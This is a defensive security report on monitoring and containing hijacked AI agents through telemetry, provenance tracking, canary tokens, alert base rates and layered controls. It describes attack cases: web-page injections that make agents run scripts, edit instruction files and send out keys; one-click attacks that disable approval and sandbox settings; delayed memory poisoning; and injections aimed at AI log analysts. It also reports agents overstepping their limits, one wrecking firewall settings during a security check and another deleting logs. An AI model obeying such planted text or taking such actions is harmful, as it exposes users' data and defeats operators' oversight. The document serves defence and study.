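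OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) notes that each new agent framework takes substantial engineering time to instrument, because someone has to find suitable places to record events, match those events to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

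Operators also need to check whether their monitoring system keeps every trace. Many systems keep only a random sample to save money, which is fine for measuring speed but bad for finding rare attacks. If a system keeps 1 percent of calls and ten calls are malicious, it has about a 90 percent chance of keeping none of them. The OpenTelemetry conventions provide for a hook that can upload a call's content to separate storage even when the system drops its trace.

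### Tracing an action back to its source

Anna's trace would show that the agent fetched the page at 10:41, opened the contract at 10:42 and sent the email at 10:43. This order suggests that the page caused the email but doesn't prove it, because Anna might have asked for the email herself. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes the problem as a graph in which operations are nodes and data flows are edges. A tool-call log contains the nodes and their times but none of the edges. In 12 of 40 successful attacks in the paper's tests, the agent recalled harmless decoy facts before sending the data. An investigator who blamed the last entry the agent read could have picked the wrong one.

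*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, says the key question is whether malicious content influenced a later tool call, an argument, a memory update or an outside action. To answer it, an operator needs links that the tool-call convention has no fields for and has to add them:

- an ID, a source and a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) for every item the agent reads
- the IDs of all items in the context when the model requested each call
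- for each memory entry, the IDs of the items it came from
- for each approval, the person who gave it and the ID of the call

Systems such as FIDES and MemLineage already track much of this to enforce their rules, so they could log it with little extra work. The list of items in the context narrows the search to content that could have influenced the call, but it doesn't show which item did.

The agent's records also don't cover what other software does. In the HiddenLayer case, those records could have linked the web page to the first command. But that command downloaded a script, which ran as a separate program and edited OpenClaw's instruction file without a tool call. Only the operating system's records would have shown that edit.

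### Rules, baselines, graphs and canary tokens

Software can search these records for attacks in several ways, and each way suits different stages of the chain.

| Method | Stages it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alert on a tool's first use | The first harmful call, lateral movement | Attacks that use the agent's everyday tools |
| Alert on a secret read followed by an outbound request | Data theft | Data sent through an approved server |
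| Baseline of normal behaviour | Reconnaissance from inside, command and control | Attacks that resemble ordinary work |
| Data-to-action graph | Initial access, persistence | Influence that the graph fails to record |
| Canary token | Reconnaissance from inside, credential theft | Attacks that touch no decoy |

Fixed rules are the simplest way to detect attacks. *The agent kill chain framework* (Girvin, 2026), a white paper for the security company Sumo Logic, proposes at least one rule for each stage of an attack. One raises an alert when a session contains more than five requests for tool descriptions or system information within 30 seconds, since a planted prompt may be causing the agent to gather information about its environment. Others flag a tool's first use, an increase in the agent's autonomy without a recorded approval, or a request to a domain that isn't on the approved list.

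The white paper reports no tests of these rules, and at least one needs changing. Its first-use rule compares a call only with earlier calls in the same session, so it would raise an alert the first time each tool was used in every session. Comparing the call with the agent's whole history would be more useful. The paper's references to ATLAS are also unreliable. For example, it describes AML.T0001 as reconnaissance by probing tools, but ATLAS uses that number for searching published research on AI models' weaknesses.

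A rule can also connect two events that are harmless separately. A coding agent may read a key file to run a test, and it may contact a new server to download a library. If it reads the key file and then contacts a new server in the same session, the software raises an alert. The rule also needs memory records, because an agent might save the key in one session and send it in another.

CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) recommends defining a baseline of normal behaviour for each agent and alerting on unexpected changes, which doesn't require a list of bad events. HiddenLayer's hijacked agent checked the same page every 30 minutes, which would stand out in an agent that works only when someone asks. But OpenClaw acts without waiting for a prompt, so its owner might already have it checking several pages on a schedule. Baselines therefore suit an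 agent with one narrow job better than a general assistant. They also need to be learned from a period without attacks, because software that learns from an agent's records during an attack will treat the attack as normal.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) builds a data-to-action graph, which links the user's prompt and the results of earlier tools to the arguments of each call. In Anna's case, such a graph would link the recipient's address to the web page instead of to her request. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), an earlier system called MindGuard finds these links in the model's attention patterns (measures of how strongly each part of the input affects the output) and detects poisoned tools with 94 to 99 percent average precision. MindGuard can't protect an agent built on a hosted model whose internals the operator can't see. TraceAegis, another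 graph-based system, doesn't need access to the internals, but it does need labelled examples for each scenario.

A canary token is a fake secret, such as an API key that grants no access, that a defender leaves where an intruder might look. HiddenLayer's agent sent the researchers every key and token the user had stored. If one of them had been a canary, a proxy could have recognised it in outgoing traffic, or the issuing service could have raised an alarm when someone tried to use it. The service's alarm would work even if the attacker had turned off all logging on the user's machine. Reading a canary should be treated as weaker evidence of an attack than sending or using it, because an agent searching a folder for an invoice may open the canary by accident.

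### What detectors catch in tests

The fastest detectors take only a few milliseconds. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) tested several on multi-turn attacks. A filter with fixed rules caught 25 percent of the attacks in 0.4 milliseconds, with no false alarms. A small trained classifier caught 66 percent in 4.6 milliseconds, and 90 percent of its alerts were correct. Detectors that looked at one turn at a time did poorly, even when using a strong language model, because the attacks were visible only across turns. This supports keeping whole traces together, though the paper attributes the size of the performance gap to the design of its test data.

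Slower detectors use a language model to judge the text. *CAITLYN* (2026) compared such judges with its own system, in which agents write defences against emerging attacks. The table shows the share of attacks each detected.

| Test set | Language-model judges | CAITLYN |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 100% | 100% |
| SafeClawBench-S240 | 50.0% | 63.7% |
| AgentDefense-S250 | 63.2% | 76.4% |

The judges also raised no false alarms on AgentDojo, but they missed a third to a half of the attacks on the harder sets. The AgentDojo results alone therefore overstate how well the judges detect attacks. CAITLYN took 2.1 to 2.5 seconds per inspection, so inspecting every result in a task with 30 tool calls would add more than a minute.

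False-alarm rates vary even more between detectors, and a detection rate means little without one. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* cites a classifier, trained on 35,000 synthetic OpenTelemetry traces, that flagged 66.7 percent of harmless data. Another, which used 16 features of each trace, caught up to 98 percent of the failures it was built to detect.

Canary tokens should help limit false alarms, since legitimate tasks have no reason to use a fake key. *AgentShield* (2026), which detects compromised agents with decoys, checked for false alarms by running all 97 AgentDojo tasks five times without attacks. Even if none of these 485 runs raises an alarm, the 95 percent confidence interval for the false-alarm rate extends to 0.8 percent. A company with 100,000 agent runs a day could still have nearly 800 false alarms daily, so it would need a longer trial on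 its own traffic.

### Nine true alerts among a thousand false ones

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, ten of them malicious. Its detector catches 90 percent of malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It will catch nine of the ten malicious calls and also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred points to a malicious call. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take about 84 hours a day, which is more than ten full-time analysts could do.

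The share of alerts that are true is

P = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of calls that are malicious, *r* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Here, π is 0.00001, *r* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.001, so P is about 0.9 percent. Perfect detection would raise P only to about 1 percent. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine calls in a million.

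This problem is hard to see in published tests because they contain so many attacks. Attacks make up roughly 17 to 81 percent of the test data in the studies that *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) compares, but 0.001 percent of the company's traffic. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends heavily on this proportion. If half of the low-latency classifier's test cases had been attacks, its precision of 90 percent would mean a false-alarm rate of about 7 percent. At that rate, a million calls a day would produce more than 70,000 false alerts.

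A second check on the flagged calls can help.

| Calls | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All calls in a day | 10 | 999,990 |
| Calls the detector flags | 9 | About 1,000 |
| Calls a second check also flags | About 8 | About 10 |

The last row assumes the second check also catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless calls it receives. Analysts would then have 18 alerts a day, nearly half of them real. But the calculation also assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Both may wrongly flag a developer's agent that installs an unfamiliar package from a new server, and then far more than ten false alerts would remain.

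Grouping alerts by trace reduces the work further. If the ten malicious calls come from one attack, an analyst can review them together, and catching one may be enough to find the rest. Alerts on an agent that can make payments also deserve attention before alerts on one that can only read public pages.

### From an alert to containment

Logging records attacks but doesn't stop them, and an agent can email a password file in a second. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, proposes measuring Time-to-Contain alongside other security metrics. OpenAI's September incident shows why this metric matters. Detection took less than a tenth of the total time, and most of the rest passed after a person had begun to review the job.

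To contain an attack, an operator has to do several things, roughly in this order:

1. Pause the agent. This includes cancelling its scheduled runs and holding any pending calls. The operator should copy its context, memory and container before rebuilding anything, because a clean image also deletes evidence.
2. Revoke its tokens and replace every key that it could read, even if the log shows no theft. This should follow the pause within minutes, because code that the attacker has installed keeps running without the agent.
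3. Trace the affected data. Working backwards from the harmful call leads to the content that prompted it. Working forwards from that content leads to other agents that read it, memory entries based on it, files they changed and people they wrote to.
4. Repair the damage. The operator rolls back the memory, restores altered settings and blocks the source so that the agent can't read it again.
5. Restart the agent with the gap closed, for example with fewer permissions.

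How much the company can learn in the third step depends on the quality of the log. If Anna's company recorded the arguments of the tool call that sent the email, it knows that one contract leaked and who has it. If it kept the default settings, it has to assume that the agent could have sent any file it had access to.

Software can carry out the first two steps without waiting for a person, but each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. In the example above, false alarms would pause agents about 1,000 times a day. It makes sense to reserve automatic pauses for alerts that are almost never wrong, such as a canary token leaving the network, and to delay only one call when an alert is weaker.

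*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes such a delay. Agents send their events to a separate logging environment, where a gate with fixed rules picks out risky actions before they run. Each of these actions waits while a language model audits it, and the model can block it. The gate greatly reduces the computing needed, since auditing all million calls at CAITLYN's speed would require 24 to 29 inspections running at all times. However, an action that no rule selects runs without an audit, so the auditor cannot stop it.

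### Logs the agent cannot alter

An attacker who controls an agent has a reason to edit its logs. HiddenLayer's script ran with the user's rights, so it could have changed any record stored under the user's account. The patching agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's example deleted firewall logs because an insider asked it to. Dehghantanha adds that an insider might disable logging to make a later attack easier.

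Operators should send each record to another machine as soon as the event happens, using an account that can add records but not change or delete them. Each record can also include a hash of the one before it, so that the hashes no longer match if someone removes or edits a record. An attacker could recompute the whole chain to hide the change, but a copy of the latest hash stored elsewhere would reveal this.

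These measures protect a record only after it arrives. A hijacked agent could still leave out an event or report a false one. Records from the tool's side are more reliable, because an email gateway or file server logs what it did, whatever the agent reported. The operator can compare the two sets and investigate any mismatch, such as a gateway that sent twelve emails when the agent reported eleven.

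### Private data in the logs

An agent's full log may contain everything its users have typed and every document it has opened. OpenTelemetry treats instructions, user messages and model outputs as sensitive, so its software should not record them by default. For production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, it recommends storing this content separately and including only a reference to it in the trace. An engineer investigating a slow agent can then read the trace without seeing users' documents, while an investigator with further permission can open both.

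Logs can also become a target. CrowdStrike describes a poisoned calculator tool, similar to the one from Invariant Labs, that gets the agent to copy the user's private key into a spare field. The key then goes to both the tool's server and the logs, where anyone with log access can read it.

Operators can replace each known secret with a keyed hash before storing the logs. An analyst could then tell that the agent read a value from a key file and later put the same value into a web request, without seeing the value. This works only for secrets the software recognises, so it may miss an unusual password in the middle of an email.

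Deleting logs early protects privacy but can destroy the record of how an attack began. In Das and colleagues' tests, a planted memory stayed inactive through 100 unrelated sessions before it took effect. If a company deletes everything after 30 days, it may find the stolen data but not the email that planted the instruction. One compromise is to delete the text early and keep the IDs, sources, hashes and links for longer. An investigator could still identify the sender and find the agents that received the same email.

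### Injections aimed at an AI analyst

Companies that get a thousand alerts a day will want a language model to read the logs first. This exposes the model to text from strangers, including the injection that hijacked the agent, and that text can also affect the model. Attackers have already tried something similar in a malware prototype from June 2025, recorded by MITRE. Check Point Research found that it contained a prompt telling AI analysis tools to report that the file was clean, but the prompt didn't work on the models the researchers tested.

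*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) considers it impossible to make such a reader immune, so it designs the detector to work even if the reader is deceived. A language model reads the agent's full history and draws a graph of where each value came from and which tools the agent called. Because an injection may mislead the model about where a value came from, the detector ignores that part of the graph and compares only the tool calls with a second graph of what the agent was authorised to do. A false explanation for the email to the stranger wouldn't help the attacker, because the email would still have no match in the second graph.

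An operator can apply the same caution to any AI analyst by treating logs as untrusted data. The analyst needs no tools that change anything, and it can choose its verdict from a short fixed list. It should be able to raise an alert's priority but not close an alert that a fixed rule has marked as serious. MITRE similarly says that audit agents may assist with approvals but a person should make the final decision.

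## How far the controls together cover the attack chain

Every control described so far has gaps, so operators have to combine several. The protection they get depends on whether one control covers another's gaps and whether the controls fail for different reasons.

### Controls mapped to stages

In February, MITRE matched mitigations to the techniques in its four OpenClaw cases. The table compares those matches with the lists in the ATLAS data that MITRE released in July. "Feb" marks a match found only in the February investigation, and "July" marks one found only in the July data. The permissions column combines the three ATLAS permission controls. Guardrails are a separate mitigation.

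| Stage and technique | Tool-call restriction | Human approval | Permissions | Segmentation | Memory hardening | Telemetry | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access: malicious web page | Feb | – | Feb | – | – | – | Both |
| Initial access: poisoned add-on | – | – | Feb | – | – | – | – |
| Execution: malicious link | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Execution: prompt injection | Feb | – | – | – | – | July | Both |
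| Execution: tool misuse | July | July | July | July | – | July | July |
| Persistence: poisoned memory or conversation | – | – | Feb | Feb | Both | Feb | Feb |
| Privilege escalation: escape to host | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Defence evasion: changed agent settings | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Credential access: through tools | – | – | Feb | July | – | – | – |
| Credential access: from agent settings | – | – | Feb | – | – | – | – |
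| Collection: private data | – | Feb | July | July | – | July | – |
| Command and control: through the agent | – | – | – | – | – | – | July |
| Exfiltration: through a tool | Both | Both | July | July | – | July | Feb |
| Impact: destroyed data | Both | Both | Both | – | – | July | Feb |

The table counts only mitigations listed for the technique itself, not for its parent category. The February investigation had no row for tool misuse or command and control, although MITRE named the HiddenLayer case after command and control.

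In the July data, five of the six controls other than guardrails apply to tool misuse and to theft through a tool, while the start of the chain depends mostly on guardrails. Some of the differences make the mapping more exact. Restricting tool calls can't keep an injection out of the model's context, and the July data lists that control only for the misuse, theft and destruction that may follow.

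Other differences are useful controls that were left out. The list of mitigations for poisoned memory went from six in February to two, Memory Hardening and red teaming. But limiting file writes, a form of segmentation, would have stopped HiddenLayer's script from editing OpenClaw's instruction files. A control may therefore still help at a stage where its cell is empty.

### Techniques with no listed control

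In February, MITRE marked the mitigations for malicious links, changed agent settings and escape to the host as "Still Under Investigation". By July, only changed settings had their own mitigation, red teaming. Red-team exercises find weak settings but don't block an attacker who finds them first.

Escape to the host still had no mitigation. Malicious links had no mitigations of their own, though their parent category had five: limits on loading software libraries, signature checks, vulnerability scanning, user training and an inventory of AI components. User training is the most relevant of these to malicious links, but it doesn't help when the agent opens the link itself.

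DepthFirst's one-click attack on OpenClaw used all three techniques in a row. An operator who relied on the July lists would have had little protection against it beyond training and whatever a red team had found. The lists for these techniques leave out better defences, such as keeping the security settings under an account that the agent can't use.

The July data also lists no mitigation for credentials taken from an agent's configuration, text planted through a public-facing application such as email, or instructions that wait for a later event. MITRE describes this delay as a way around controls that restrict tools only during the turn in which untrusted data arrives. Trust labels that stay with the conversation, and with anything the agent saves from it, close that gap.

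The only control that matched poisoned add-ons in February no longer does. MITRE now lists measures such as code signing and red teaming for AI software from outside suppliers. A signature identifies a package's publisher but doesn't show that the package is safe. Deng and colleagues cite an audit that found security vulnerabilities in about 26 percent of community-contributed agent tools.

MITRE may fill some of these gaps soon. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. The project it describes helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques but only "10+" mitigations, so the list of attacks appears to be growing faster than the list of defences.

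### What each defence costs, by stage

Brodt and colleagues rated defences by the stage they act on, their effect on usability and the effort they take. Their paper is a review without experiments, so the ratings are their judgements. The table shows the ratings for the defences closest to the controls in earlier sections.

| Defence | Stage | Loss of usability | Effort to install | Effort to maintain |
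|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-then-execute | Initial access | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Separate handling of instructions and data | Initial access | High | High | Medium |
| User confirmation | Persistence, actions on objective | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Memory resetting | Persistence | High | High | Low |
| Least-privilege tool access | Lateral movement | Medium | High | Medium |
| Component isolation | Lateral movement | Low | Medium | High |
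| Sandboxing | Actions on objective | High | High | Low |
| Canary tokens | Actions on objective | Low | Low | Low |
| Behavioural monitoring | Actions on objective | Low | High | Medium |

Brodt and colleagues conclude that every defence that prevents an attack, instead of making it less likely or limiting the damage, significantly reduces usability. They class only sandboxing and the separate handling of instructions and data as purely preventive, and a third defence as preventive under strict policies. Their usability rating for separating instructions from data fits the tests in which CaMeL roughly halved the number of completed tasks. How much sandboxing reduces usability depends more on the job. A coding agent confined to its project folder may lose little, while an email assistant can't work without outside servers.

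The review found seven defences for the final stage, three for command and control, three for lateral movement, and none for reconnaissance by the prompt. The shortage is worst for attacks that spread to other users' agents. Two of the three defences against lateral movement work only within a single device. The third checks for outputs that copy their inputs, which a self-replicating prompt would produce, so it acts only after the first agent is infected.

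For the other two stages, controls designed for different stages provide partial protection. An agent following a planted prompt can list only the files and tools it can reach, so narrow permissions limit what the attacker can discover. Command and control requires both a lasting foothold and an agent that fetches untrusted data from the internet, so removing either one ends the remote control, even without a defence designed for that stage.

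### HiddenLayer's attack against every control

HiddenLayer's attack needs a first command, a download, an edit to the instruction files, repeated visits to the researchers' page and a final request that sends the keys out. The table shows the earliest step at which each control would have affected the attack.

| Control | Step it affects | Effect | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call restriction | First command | Stops it | Someone has labelled the page as trusted |
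| Fixed plan | First command | Stops it, because a summary needs no command | The user's request does need commands |
| Human approval | First command | Stops it if the user refuses | The user approves out of habit |
| Task-based permissions | First command | Stops it if the task excludes the command line | The agent always has command-line access |
| Delegated user rights alone | Theft of keys | Little, because the script already had the user's rights | The user has broad rights |
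| Segmentation | Download, edit, theft | Stops all three with file and network limits | The attacker uses an approved server and a permitted folder |
| Memory hardening | Next session | Stops the planted lines if the software checks signatures | The script can read the signing key |
| Telemetry | Every step | Only reveals it, unless an alert pauses the agent | The records sit where the script can edit them |

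Rate limits, which are part of segmentation, would at most have slowed the attack, because the agent made few requests and needed only one to send out the keys.

Four of these controls act at the same point, the first call to the command-line tool. All four would be weaker if the user had asked OpenClaw to install a program by following a web page's instructions. The plan and the permissions would have to include commands, the label check would refer each command to the user, and the user would expect such requests. The sandbox would still limit the damage because it doesn't depend on why the command ran.

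### Controls that fail together

Operators often justify several layers of defence by multiplying the layers' failure rates. If each of four controls misses 10 percent of attacks and the controls fail independently, 1 in 10,000 attacks (0.1⁴) gets past all four.

Now suppose that a shared weakness defeats all the controls in a share *s* of attacks and that, in the rest, each control independently misses a share *q*. The share of attacks that get past *n* controls is

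P = s + (1 − s)qⁿ.

With *s* at 5 percent, *q* has to be about 5.3 percent for each control to miss 10 percent of attacks overall, as before.

| Number of controls | Attacks that succeed if controls fail independently | Attacks that succeed with a 5 percent shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 5.3% |
| Three | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Four | 0.01% | 5.0% |

With the shared weakness, about 1 attack in 20 succeeds, 500 times as many as if the controls failed independently. The second control still helps, but the third and fourth add almost nothing. Halving the shared weakness would stop more attacks than adding ten more controls of the same kind.

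The percentages are only illustrative, but agents do have shared weaknesses of this kind.

| Shared weakness | Controls it can defeat together | What removes the link |
|---|---|---|
| Security settings that the agent's gateway can change | Human approval and the sandbox, as in the one-click attack | Settings held by a separate program and account |
| A wrong trust label | Tool-call checks and labels on memory | Permissions and network limits that ignore labels |
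| A user who approves everything | Label checks, changes to permissions and confirmation of memories | Limits that no approval can lift |
| One account for everything on the machine | Protection of stored keys, memory files and local logs | A sandbox, and logs sent to another machine |

These examples suggest choosing controls that don't all rely on the same information. A label check depends on knowing where the text came from, and a permission limit depends on a correct list of rights, while a network boundary depends on neither. Adding a second label check from another supplier would give less extra protection than adding a different kind of control, because both label checks could rely on the same wrong label.

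### Repeated attempts and early detection

Attackers can retry, so a small chance per attempt adds up. The table assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Attempts | At least one success, at 1 in 10,000 each | At least one success, at 1 in 20 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 100 | 1% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Nearly 100% |

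The right-hand column fits an attacker who sends the same email to many companies, each with a 5 percent chance of having the shared weakness. A single company usually either has the weakness or lacks it. The first attempt may succeed against a company that has it, while repeating the attack on one without it gains little.

Telemetry can't block an attempt by itself, but it can limit the number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the operator notices a failed attempt and shuts the attacker out with probability *d*. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

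p / (p + (1 − p)d).

With *p* at 1 percent and no detection, an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed. If the operator notices 10 percent of failed attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 9 percent, and if the operator notices half of them, to about 2 percent. These figures assume that the attacker can't return from another address after being noticed, so the operator has to act on the method or fix the weakness rather than only block the sender. Someone also has to investigate blocked calls, which an operator may be tempted to ignore because the control worked.

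### Tests that add or remove one part

Several of the systems in earlier sections were tested with and without one of their parts, which shows how much that part contributes.

| Test | Without the added part | With it |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES on AgentDojo: enforcement added to hidden variables | 21 attacks succeeded | None succeeded |
| AgentSys on AgentDojo: validator and clean-up added to isolated readers | 2.2% of attacks succeeded | 0.8% succeeded |
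| CaMeL on a multi-agent AgentDojo: separate channels added to protected agents | 0.2% of attacks succeeded | None succeeded |
| MemLineage in a scripted test: lineage rule added to signatures | One of three kinds of attack stopped | All three stopped |

Adding a layer of defense reduced successful attacks in all four tests. AgentSys's extra models stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that isolation had missed. In the other three tests, the added layer stopped all the remaining attacks.

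In other tests, some layers added nothing, such as Noyan's ban on risky combinations of permissions. Some agents could get around other layers, such as the removal of the memory-reading tool in Leong's tests.

Each test varied the parts of one system against one kind of attack. No test combined a tool-call check, narrow permissions, a sandbox, hardened memory and monitoring against the same attack, so the results can't show how often all five would fail at once.

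Deng and colleagues criticise defences that protect only one part of an agent, because they leave gaps for attacks that unfold over a long interaction. One of their OpenClaw cases involved no attacker. Asked for a security check, the agent changed firewall settings and restarted services until the system became inaccessible. Each tool call seemed justified by itself. A check for untrusted data would have found none, but a permission limit that let the agent inspect settings without changing them would have prevented the outage.

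Operators can test their own combination of controls by imitating an attack chain, switching off one control at a time and recording how far the attack gets. This won't reveal a weakness that several controls share, so some runs should simulate one directly, for example with a user who approves every request. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for emulating attacks on AI systems, starting with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. MITRE plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for simulating attackers.

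### Relying on a more robust model

A model that ignores planted instructions stops the attack before any other control has to act. It doesn't block legitimate tasks, whereas some of the strictest system controls halved the number completed. It can also help against attacks that a tool-call check can't stop, such as planted text meant to make the agent give its user a false answer.

Some undefended models resisted all of AgentDojo's attacks, so models have improved enough to make this a serious option. But the choice of model makes a large difference. In Leong's memory tests, some models nearly always sent mail to the attacker, while others mostly didn't save the planted instruction.

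A defence with a low attack success rate in tests can still fail, because attacks adapted to it succeed far more often than the fixed attacks used in those tests. No frontier model withstood the attacks in the public competition that Peters-Gill and colleagues cite.

Brodt and colleagues class safety training as a measure that makes attacks less likely but doesn't prevent them. They rate its effect on usability as low but the effort it takes as high, because it requires retraining or fine-tuning. Adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks in advance, also has to be repeated as new attacks appear. Most operators can't do this and depend on the company that supplies the model.

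A robust model and an enforced limit work well together because they tend to fail for different reasons. An injection's wording may mislead the model, but it doesn't change which folders an access token can open. If a model follows 1 percent of injections and an independent limit misses 10 percent of the resulting calls, 0.1 percent of attacks get through. This calculation is less reliable when the second layer is also a language model, such as a classifier or a critic, because the same text may mislead both.

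### Attacks that skip or merge stages

Attacks on agents may not follow a fixed sequence, so an operator who puts a control at each stage of a kill chain may spend money on stages that an attacker never uses. Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers skip and merge stages, and describe their model as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". They value it for replacing the single category of prompt injection with a detailed picture of how attacks unfold, and for helping operators assess risk across the whole chain. An application that an attacker can enter, but that offers no lasting foothold, no path to other systems and no powerful actions, is less dangerous than one that allows all seven stages.

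Their list of 36 cases shows how much the objection matters in practice.

| Stage | Cases that used it |
|---|---|
| Initial access | 36 |
| Privilege escalation (jailbreaking) | 33 |
| Reconnaissance by the prompt | 1 |
| Persistence | 17 |
| Command and control through the model | 2 |
| Lateral movement | 11 |
| Actions on objective | 36 |

Fourteen cases used none of the four stages between jailbreaking and the final action, so even perfect controls on all four would not have affected those attacks. In the other 22, such controls would have broken the chain somewhere, but the attacker might already have done some harm in the first run. The objection is therefore right about controls in the middle of the chain, which can't replace a check on the final action.

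Every case had an entry and a final action, and nobody can yet block the entry reliably. This is a good reason for the July ATLAS data to focus on tool misuse, theft and destruction. Tool-call controls still don't cover every final action, because three of the 36 cases ended in a manipulated or harmful answer, with no tool call to block.

Five other cases ended with the attacker running code on a machine. At that point the attacker no longer needs the model, so the operator depends on the sandbox, the network boundary and the operating system's records. An agent with command-line access therefore needs these protections even if its tool-call checks have passed every test.
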